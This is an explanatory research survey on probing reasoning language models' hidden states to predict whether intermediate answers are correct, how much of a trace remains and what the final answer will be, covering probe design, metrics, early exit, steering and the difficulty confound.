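# Hidden-state signals of reasoning progress and answer correctness

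## What is being read from a reasoning model's hidden states?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, sits between an opening marker and a closing marker, and the answer comes after. The model computes each next word of the trace from internal activations, called hidden states, which users don't see. Small classifiers trained on these hidden states can partly predict whether an answer in the trace is right, how much of the trace remains, and what the final answer will be. Researchers use these predictions to cut reasoning short and to study why models keep reasoning after their answer has stopped changing.

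### Long traces and overthinking

A trace reads like someone working aloud, who tries an approach, reaches an answer to the whole question, doubts it and tries again. An answer that appears in the trace before the final one is an intermediate answer, and one trace may contain several. Sometimes the doubts have little to do with the question. In NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They’re Right*, a short article for general readers, DeepSeek-R1 is asked what 1 + 1 equals. The trace reaches 2 almost at once, then continues into binary arithmetic, Boolean algebra and further reasoning.

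Researchers call this overthinking. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the first broad study of it in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Asked for 2 plus 3, o1-like models used on average 1,953% more tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) than conventional models did, and one response worked the sum 13 times. On three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. The length is partly a by-product of training. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a prototype of R1, grew longer during training while its benchmark scores rose.

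More recently, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, studied traces from six models. They cut each trace at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from every cut, and found the earliest point at which accuracy peaked. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. Part of that drop may be luck, because the peak is a maximum picked in hindsight from a finite sample. The 64.3% also depends on the definition of overthinking, which counts a trace whose answers are wrong at every cut as overthinking from its first token. Still, most of the later steps they measured left accuracy unchanged.

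Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes much of this as a failure to stop, in which models do not recognise that they have reached a correct answer. The model may have no internal information that the answer is right, or it may have that information but not use it to end the trace. The text of the trace looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason to examine the hidden states.

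### Where hidden states come from

A language model produces one token at a time. Each token enters as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms what is at the current position. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

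$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The hidden state at a given token and layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$, the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model turns this sum into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again for the new token. A model with 36 layers that writes a trace of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 hidden states.

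Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a hidden state at token 200 contains nothing from later tokens. If it predicts an answer that appears 800 tokens later, the prediction relies on what the model had computed by token 200. The hidden state can also contain information that is missing from the text, because it can encode much more than the single word or fragment that comes next.

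### How a probe works, and what its success means

A probe is a small predictor that estimates one property from a model's hidden states. To train one, researchers run the model on a set of questions and save the hidden states at chosen tokens and layers. They label each saved state, for instance with 1 if the answer just stated is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then they fit the probe to these pairs without changing the model's own weights, and score it on questions not used in training.

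One trace supplies many hidden states, all from the same question, so it is easy to put some in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then score higher by recognising the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of leak inflated results in the same author's earlier work. Splitting the data by question rather than by hidden state prevents it.

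The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant $b$, and converts the sum to a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. A neural-network probe adds a layer of nonlinear units between the hidden state and the output, so it can also respond to combinations of features. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed for a two-layer probe of this kind, but their search over sizes often ended at a linear one.

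Linear and neural-network probes usually read one token, while an attention probe reads many and learns how much weight to give each. In its simplest form it has a learned vector $q$, gives token $t$ the weight $a_t = \exp(q \cdot h_t) / \sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)$, and classifies the weighted sum $\sum_t a_t h_t$. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. Averaged over positions in the text, the attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and the linear probe 31.85%, where chance is about 28%. This suggests that only some tokens carry the information.

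A flexible probe may work out the answer itself from information in the hidden states, rather than read an answer already there. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This check is weaker than it looks because random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would fail on those questions whatever its capacity. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations, which tests more directly whether the probe is working out the answer itself.

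If the probe passes, it has shown that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built synthetic tasks in which some properties of the input were of no use to the model, and probes still recovered those properties well above chance. Models therefore encode some information incidentally, which casts doubt on the common belief, recorded in Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that linear probes reveal features the network itself relies on. A probe may also have detected something correlated with its target, such as the difficulty of the question, and later layers may never use the direction that the probe found.

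Evidence of use takes an intervention. One option is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden state,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered. If it does not, the case stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Kirin likens a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds from outside whether or not they mean anything to the patient.

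### History: probing for truth and self-knowledge, 2022 to 2024

Probes are older than reasoning models. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers mostly used them to look for grammatical information, such as parts of speech, in a layer's activations. Interest in truth came with large language models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. Burns and colleagues (2022) and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that a model's activations after it processes a statement predict fairly well whether the statement is true. Burns and colleagues did this without true/false labels. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues used hidden states to predict errors in a model's own answers. All of this work concerned ordinary language models, which state something or answer briefly, so there was one answer to judge and no long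 stretch of text over which the judgement could change.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, and a probe can predict different things at every token of that trace. For example, a model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. It might write a trace of 1,000 tokens and then correctly answer 60.

| Step (tokens) | What the text does | Is the current answer right? | Tokens left after the step | Which answer will the model finally give? |
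|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1–100) | Counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5 | No answer yet | 900 | 60 |
| 2 (101–150) | Adds them and states 70 | Wrong | 850 | 60 |
| 3 (151–250) | Subtracts the 10 multiples of 10 that it had counted twice; states 60 | Right | 750 | 60 |
| 4 (251–600) | Re-checks by last digit: six numbers in every ten qualify, so 60 | Right | 400 | 60 |
| 5 (601–1,000) | Re-checks by counting the numbers that do not qualify: 40, which leaves 60 | Right | 0 | 60 |

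A correctness signal is information in hidden states that predicts whether an answer is right. A progress signal is information that predicts relative position in the trace or the number of tokens left. Labeling the current answer as right or wrong requires an answer key. Labels for the number of tokens left and for the model's final answer require only the finished trace, since the final-answer label is whatever the model answered, correct or not.

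The targets differ at step 2. The answer in the text is 70, the correctness label is "wrong", and the final-answer label is already 60 because the trace ends with that answer. A probe that output 70 at this point would be counted as wrong about the final answer, even if 70 was a fair reading of the model's state at the time. If the model had kept 70 and spent the same 850 tokens confirming it, the progress column would be unchanged, every final-answer label would be 70, and every intermediate answer would be wrong.

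In the original trace, though, the targets are easy to confuse because they change together: the wrong answer comes early and the right ones come late. A probe that detected only position could label every answer after token 200 correct and make no mistakes. Progress probes have a similar weakness. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) labels each token by its relative position, in ten equal bins, and warns that such labels can partly reflect the token count and the expected length of the trace rather than the model's grasp of how the solution is going.

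Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, separated the targets experimentally. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, simple yes-or-no questions about sums and made it write a few lines before its verdict. At each token they computed how much more probability the model gave to continuing with "yes" than with "no". In a task that compared two sums, the model was right only 84.4% of the time, but whenever this preference stabilized before the verdict, it matched the verdict the model went on to give. In eight incorrect responses, the preference stabilized on the wrong verdict, on average about 19 tokens before the verdict appeared. The preference therefore tracked the model's coming output rather than the correct answer. It was also partly separable from position in the response. These responses were short, templated and far simpler than a real reasoning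 trace, but their simplicity made an exact measurement possible.

### Measures and interventions

For yes-or-no targets such as correctness, the usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe scores two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2, it orders three of the four right–wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

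AUROC depends only on how a probe's scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) does. It is computed by grouping answers by the probe's score, taking the gap between the average score and the fraction of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 answers all get 0.9 and 80 of them are right, the error is 0.10. Both measures are needed, because a probe can have low calibration error and still be useless for choosing between answers. For example, if 80% of answers are right, a probe that gives every answer 0.8 has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

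Mean absolute error, the average size of a probe's errors, is the natural score for predictions of progress. A probe might predict 600 remaining tokens after step 3, when the actual number is 750, and 500 after step 4, when the actual number is 400. Its errors are 150 and 100 tokens, so its mean absolute error is 125 tokens.

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone cuts off its trace and makes it answer immediately. Boppana and colleagues insert the end-of-thinking marker and the opening of an answer field, then read the probabilities of the four options. In the invented trace, a cut after step 2 would probably yield 70. The method needs no probe, but it puts the model in a position it would not have reached through its own writing, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this lowers the smaller models' accuracy.

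A forced answer is settled once it stops changing as more of the trace is included; here that might be 60, from the end of step 3. An answer that can be extracted early may still change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as stable only if it is correct at a given cut and at every later one. Halfway through the trace, between 0 and 18.8% of traces met that standard, depending on which model wrote the trace and which one answered. At 80% of the trace, the highest figure was 44.4%. These percentages include traces that end in a wrong answer, which probably lowers them.

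Early exit means stopping the trace before the model would end it and answering from the reasoning so far. Exiting after step 3 saves 750 tokens and gives the answer 60, while exiting after step 2 saves 850 tokens and gives 70. Guan and colleagues distinguish early exit, which is decided during reasoning, from a token budget, which is fixed beforehand, and from routing, which determines before the first token whether the model should reason at all.

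Steering changes the hidden states during generation by adding a vector $v$, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector may be a probe's weights, or the average hidden state in one condition minus the average in another. For example, someone could take the average state late in many traces, subtract the average state early in them, and add the difference at step 3 to see whether the re-checking gets shorter. A direction built in this way to track progress is a thinking progress vector. When steering changes behaviour, Barez and colleagues treat it as evidence that the direction has causal influence, but they warn that directions often fail to transfer to other tasks or models and that steering may work through an unintended mechanism. Steering may also affect the hidden signal without changing the output. In the yes-or-no experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it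 slightly shifted the preference between "yes" and "no" but did not reliably flip the model's written verdicts.

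## Can a probe tell whether an intermediate answer is correct?

In mathematics, a probe can often tell whether an intermediate answer is correct, at least well enough to rank right answers above wrong ones. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, in which Zhang and colleagues probed one hidden state per intermediate answer in the traces of six reasoning models. Later results suggest that the signal is less specific to reasoning models than they concluded.

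### Cutting and labeling the traces

To separate the answers within a trace, Zhang and colleagues split it into paragraphs and looked for phrases that tend to open a new attempt: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". They grouped the paragraphs of each attempt into a chunk. They then gave the chunks and the true answer to a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracted each chunk's answer, if it had one, and marked it right or wrong. Chunks without an answer were merged into the nearest chunk that had one. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5, the opening count of multiples would join the chunk that states 70.

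Each merged chunk is represented by a single vector, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. By that token, the model has usually written the answer.

Five of the six models are versions of Llama and Qwen with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (harder competition problems, with the 2025 exam as the test set) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). Up to 1,000 training questions per dataset gave roughly 4,000 to 9,000 labeled answers for each fine-tuned model.

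The training and test questions are separate, but Zhang and colleagues discarded every trace longer than 30,000 tokens, which removed about a quarter of the KnowLogic training questions for the smallest model. The results therefore exclude the longest traces, where stopping early would save the most tokens.

### The probe and its loss

For the hidden state $e_i$ of chunk $i$, the two-layer probe outputs the probability that the chunk's answer is right:

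$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big).$$

The matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The search over settings dropped the middle layer, leaving a linear probe, in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The selection rule favored linear probes because it took the smallest of the ten most accurate probes.

Most intermediate answers from a strong model are right, so a probe could reach high accuracy by calling everything right. Zhang and colleagues countered this with a weighted loss, which training minimizes:

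$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w\,\alpha\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. If 80% of answers are right, $w$ is 0.25. Four right answers then count as much as one wrong answer, so the two classes have equal total weight. The factor $\alpha$ adjusts this balance and was chosen in the search from values between 0.3 and 3.

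The weighting can distort the probe's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the probe's odds equal the true odds multiplied by $w\alpha$, so its scores are true probabilities only if $w\alpha$ is 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the training answers were right and the search chose $\alpha = 2$, which makes $w\alpha$ about 0.6. An ideal probe would then give a score of 0.84 to answers that are right 90% of the time. On GSM8K and MATH, the search always chose an $\alpha$ of 2 or 3, which offsets much of the effect of $w$ and probably helped calibration.

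### Ranking and calibration

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 for every model and dataset, though their transfer results include one lower score, 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. Scores are higher on mathematics than on logic, and generally higher for larger models. The most striking score, above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, is based on 104 answers to 25 problems. Answers within one trace tend to be right or wrong together, so this sample is closer to 25 independent cases than to 104.

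Zhang and colleagues also describe the calibration error as below 0.1, but their table has values up to 0.14. Of its 24 entries, 18 are below 0.10, three are at 0.10 and three are above it. Two of the three highest are on AIME, and the third is for QwQ-32B on MATH. The scores matter because the researchers used them to end traces at the first answer that scored high enough, which cut tokens by about 24% at roughly the same accuracy.

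On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B has a calibration error of only 0.03, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. It labels nearly every answer right, including 99% of those that are. Its accuracy is 83%, and its precision (the share of answers labeled right that are right) is also 83%.

The opposite problem appears on AIME, where the accuracy, precision and recall of the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting 12% for every answer would score about 0.10, and the probe scored 0.11. Its AUROC of 0.80 means it ranked the answers better than chance, but its probabilities were no better than that constant prediction.

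### Transfer to other kinds of question

A probe that detects correctness in general should work on questions unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on one dataset and tested them on the others. Each cell gives AUROC, then calibration error.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
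| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe transfers between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in accuracy. On AIME, its ranking of answers holds up better than its probabilities. This is expected, because the probe was trained on a dataset where most answers are right, so it overestimates the chance that an answer is right on a dataset where few are.

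Transfer from mathematics to logic looks poor, with the GSM8K probe scoring 0.56 on KnowLogic and the MATH probe 0.63, but a probe trained on KnowLogic itself reaches only 0.67. That probe also ranks answers better on all three mathematics sets than on KnowLogic. Much of the weakness is therefore due to how little correctness signal a probe can read from this model on KnowLogic. The MATH probe is only 0.04 below the KnowLogic probe there, while the GSM8K probe is close to guessing.

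Even between math datasets, how well a probe transfers depends on the model. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on GSM8K. The tables for the other five models are only partly usable. They all give the same three scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which is almost certainly a copying error and makes the listed gains and losses meaningless. The scores for probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on do differ between models.

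### Prediction before the answer appears

A probe can also predict whether an answer will be correct from a hidden state in the middle of a chunk, before the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues saved the hidden state at the end of every paragraph, labeled it by whether the next answer was correct, and trained a probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79%. Compared with that peak, it was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at the halfway point and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

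These accuracies of 65%, 69% and 74% are less impressive than they seem, because about 70% of this model's test answers were right, judging by the ordinary probe's precision and recall. A rule that calls every answer right would beat the probe early in the chunk and match it at the halfway point. The weighted loss discourages the probe from learning that rule, so a low accuracy doesn't mean there is no signal. AUROC is better evidence, and it also rises closer to the answer.

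A probe could also succeed here without looking ahead, because many chunks re-check an answer that the trace has already reached, and a re-check usually ends in the same answer. In the invented trace, a probe that reads the state early in step 4 could detect that the 60 from step 3 was right, which would look like a prediction about the next answer. Testing only the first answer in each trace, or only chunks that change the answer, would distinguish detecting an earlier answer's correctness from predicting the next one's.

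Some evidence comes from earlier in the response, when there is usually no previous answer to look back at. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state after the first reasoning step to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The AUROC was 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B, a non-reasoning model, and 0.686 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A classifier using only the text of the first step reached 0.59 on the 3B model.

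*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) probes even earlier, at the last token of the question. Two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote solutions of at most 512 tokens to problems from three mathematics datasets. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before the model had written anything, a small neural network predicted whether it would succeed with 60% to 76.4% accuracy.

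For comparison, Afzal and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to make the same prediction from the question alone. It was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time, always less often than the probe. The gap was sometimes small. On Chinese school problems with Mistral-7B, the probe scored 67.1% and BERT 65.5%.

The probe's score did not always improve as the response went on. On olympiad problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.4% before the response and 75.9% at its end. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its score rose from 60% to 69.4%. With Mistral-7B on AQuA, BERT slightly outscored the probe between 60% and 90% of the way through the response. Afzal and colleagues found that this model's failed solutions often include a remark that the answer options must be wrong, which a text classifier can learn to detect.

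A probe applied before the model generates its first token can't check an answer, because none exists yet. It can only pick up information about the question and how likely the model is to solve it.

### Does training on long reasoning strengthen the signal?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to reason makes the correctness of its answers easier to probe. They trained the same kind of probe on a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and an ordinary chat model built from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the two on MATH. The chat model's probe was much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones and had a higher calibration error. The gap remained when they tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers only.

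However, the two probes were trained on different data. The chat model writes one short solution per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples. The reasoning model's probe had 6,259 because each trace contains several answers. Long traces also often include several attempts at the same problem, and whether their results agree is good evidence about whether the answer is correct. The hidden state can include that evidence even if the reasoning model is no better than the chat model at assessing its own answers. A fairer test would match the number of examples and have both models read the same text.

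*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) finds a strong signal of correctness in ordinary models. Its verifier, LiLaVe, was built mainly for Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe takes the hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens of a solution. It scores each of these 80 states with a set of decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, and then averages the scores. Training used 1,000 questions per dataset, with five solutions to each.

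LiLaVe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the 500 MATH problems that Zhang and colleagues also used for testing. Their probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.84 on intermediate answers. The tasks are not identical, but LiLaVe's result shows that a verifier can read a signal of correctness from a non-reasoning model of the same size when it gets more examples and more hidden states. Across five sets of mathematics problems, LiLaVe scored between 0.78 and 0.93. Asking the model to rate its own confidence gave 0.60 to 0.79, and using the probabilities of the last tokens gave 0.63 to 0.81. The better of two full language models trained as verifiers on more than 250,000 examples beat LiLaVe on three of the five sets.

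LiLaVe transferred unevenly between datasets. A version trained on GSM8K scored 0.84 on MATH, while one trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53 on simple linear equations.

In one experiment, Piotrowski and colleagues used different models to write the solutions and to supply the hidden states for the verifier. Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions, and the verifier scored them from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states as it processed them. The AUROC on MATH was 0.91, compared with 0.93 from Phi's own states. On GSM8K, both gave 0.83. Since Llama's states do about as well, most of the signal can come from reading the solution, and little of it needs to be information available only to the model that wrote it. The experiment used short solutions and would be worth repeating on long traces.

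Yuan and colleagues compared nine models using the same method, a linear probe on the last token, trained on 100 MATH problems and tested on 200 held-out ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.852. Two ordinary models scored lower, Qwen2.5-7B at 0.737 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.811, which fits the claim that reasoning training helps. But a third ordinary model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored higher, at 0.956.

Those numbers may partly reflect how the models failed. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest cross-validation score, 0.977, but it solved only 33% of the problems, while the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family solved 65%. The larger model's much worse result suggests problems with length or formatting, and a probe on the last token could be detecting unfinished responses rather than mathematical errors. The comparisons show that the signal exists without long reasoning training, but not whether such training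 strengthens it.

### Judging single steps

A reasoning trace can go wrong long before it states an intermediate answer. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) trains a probe to judge each reasoning step. The probe takes either the hidden states of all layers at every token in the step, or attention weights and next-token scores. It runs them through a small transformer, averages over the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. It has fewer than 10 million parameters.

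The training data consisted of about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 labeled the steps after being given the correct answer. In another, the model that wrote the solutions labeled the steps itself. The baselines were process reward models, which are separate language models that score each step from its text. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Wrong steps are rare in some datasets, so Ni and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows what share of flagged steps are wrong as the probe catches more of the wrong steps. Guessing scores roughly the share of all steps that are wrong, rather than 0.5. For Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, guessing averaged 0.129 on mathematics and 0.368 on planning and general-knowledge questions. The self-labeled ReProbe scored 0.498 on mathematics, slightly below the best reward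 model's 0.514. It scored 0.667 on planning and general knowledge, which neither had trained on, compared with the reward model's 0.595.

In MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), Artem Shelmanov, one of ReProbe's developers, explains the difference by saying that confidence "is something that is more or less universal across domains". This is plausible, but if the probe measures confidence, it will miss errors the model is confident about.

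The results are mixed for reasoning models. Ni and colleagues repeated the test on two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, treating each sentence as a step. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ReProbe averaged 0.447 across all datasets and the best reward model averaged 0.427. On the 32-billion-parameter model, ReProbe averaged 0.585 and the best reward model averaged 0.613. This reversal was mostly due to GSM8K, where ReProbe scored 0.535 and the reward model scored 0.930.

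ReProbe also used the scores to choose among ten responses from the 1.7B model. Its choices were right 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for a single response. Picking the response with the highest token probabilities, which needs no training, did equally well.

A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a probe on a reasoning model's activations as it evaluated solutions, to predict whether their reasoning was valid. The probe scored about 89% where the model's own verdict was correct, but below 50% where the model had wrongly accepted faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer. The probe had probably learned to predict the model's verdict, which was usually right. Adding the difficult cases to its training data helped little.

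### Using the signal to repair reasoning

If a model's hidden states contain information that an answer is wrong, changing those states might fix the answer. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states of two ordinary models during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. They also blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt, and at equal weights the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. The blending result is weak evidence about the error signal because blending also disturbs everything else in the hidden state.

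Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *ChainSearch*, training a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a number puzzle. The player combines six numbers to reach a target and may return to an earlier state. A computer can check whether the target is still reachable from any state, so every step has an exact label without a second model as judge. Linear probes predicted better than chance from early on whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

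Nwadike and colleagues searched for directions in attention heads, MLPs and the running sum of the layers' outputs, and even optimized some directions to make correct answers more likely. Steering along them never consistently improved the model's solutions. They also point out that the last layer, which Zhang and colleagues used, is a poor place to intervene because the computation that produced the signal is already over. A tiny model trained on one puzzle may not resemble a large reasoning model, but it allowed a search that would take a great deal of compute at full size.

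### Tests on newer reasoning models

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems. Their probe reads two layers at successive steps of the trace and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The AUROC was 0.81 for both models, close to the earlier results on MATH.

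Subhnil and colleagues also built a strong baseline that uses no hidden states, only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks and where the final answer appears. It scored 0.78 on the 4B model's traces and 0.77 on the 8B model's. They had decided beforehand that a probe must beat this baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this probe did not. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the hidden states contain some information that those features miss, though not very much.

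The errors that the probe misses are more troubling than its average performance suggests. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from successive points in each wrong trace and counted how often it reached a right answer. Some traces stayed recoverable throughout, while others were recoverable until one step, after which almost every restart failed. On the 8B model, the probe scored 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable at 0.5 or higher, and 81% of those that a single step had ruined. It did about as badly on problems that the model could hardly ever solve. The probe was well calibrated overall because wrong traces were a minority.

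The probe's failure to score ruined traces lower than recoverable ones comes at least partly from how it was trained, since a second probe, trained differently on the same layers, did score them lower. Another possible explanation is that the first probe measures something like the model's confidence, which may be no lower when every continuation leads to the same kind of failure than when the model is right. Finding the step that ruined a trace was harder still, and no single probe did it better than a rule based only on the trace's length.

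*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports a smaller test on the same model family, with Brier scores ranging from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model was right. Always predicting a model's average accuracy would score 0.16 if 80% of its answers were right and 0.09 if 90% were.

Even a predictor that ignores both the hidden states and the trace can do well. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) scored each of DeepSeek-R1's attempts by how often its other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and reached an AUROC of 0.873.

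## Do correctness probes read the answer or the difficulty of the question?

That predictor works because some questions are much harder than others, and a probe can use the same differences in difficulty. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 9 times in 10 and a hard one once in 10. A probe that detects only which question is being answered gives every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Ten attempts at each question produce 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones in total, which form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

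| Right answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Pairs | Probe's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The credit across all 100 pairs adds up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within either question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. This is the difficulty confound, in which a probe scores well by detecting hard questions rather than by judging the answer.

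In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, published in September 2026, Yigit Utku Bulut writes the general rule as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions the pooled AUROC is still 0.90, but only 0.36% of the pairs share a question, so the probe's performance on those pairs hardly affects the total. With one attempt per question, $\lambda$ is zero.

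A probe can learn what hard questions have in common and detect it in new ones, so keeping training and test questions separate doesn't remove the confound. Subhnil and colleagues trained their 4B probe with and without overlap between the two sets. The AUROC was 0.817 when 97.6% of the test traces shared a question with the training set, and 0.814 when none did. The overlap made almost no difference, but the probe could still have benefited a lot from detecting difficulty.

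### An early signal that disappears within questions

Bulut's most direct test used a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Bulut tried to reproduce a result from Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which reported an AUROC of 0.84 from hidden states only four tokens into the response. David had one trace per problem. Having 256 let Bulut score the same probe within problems as well as across them. The within-problem test used the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, for a total of 5,632 attempts.

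| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

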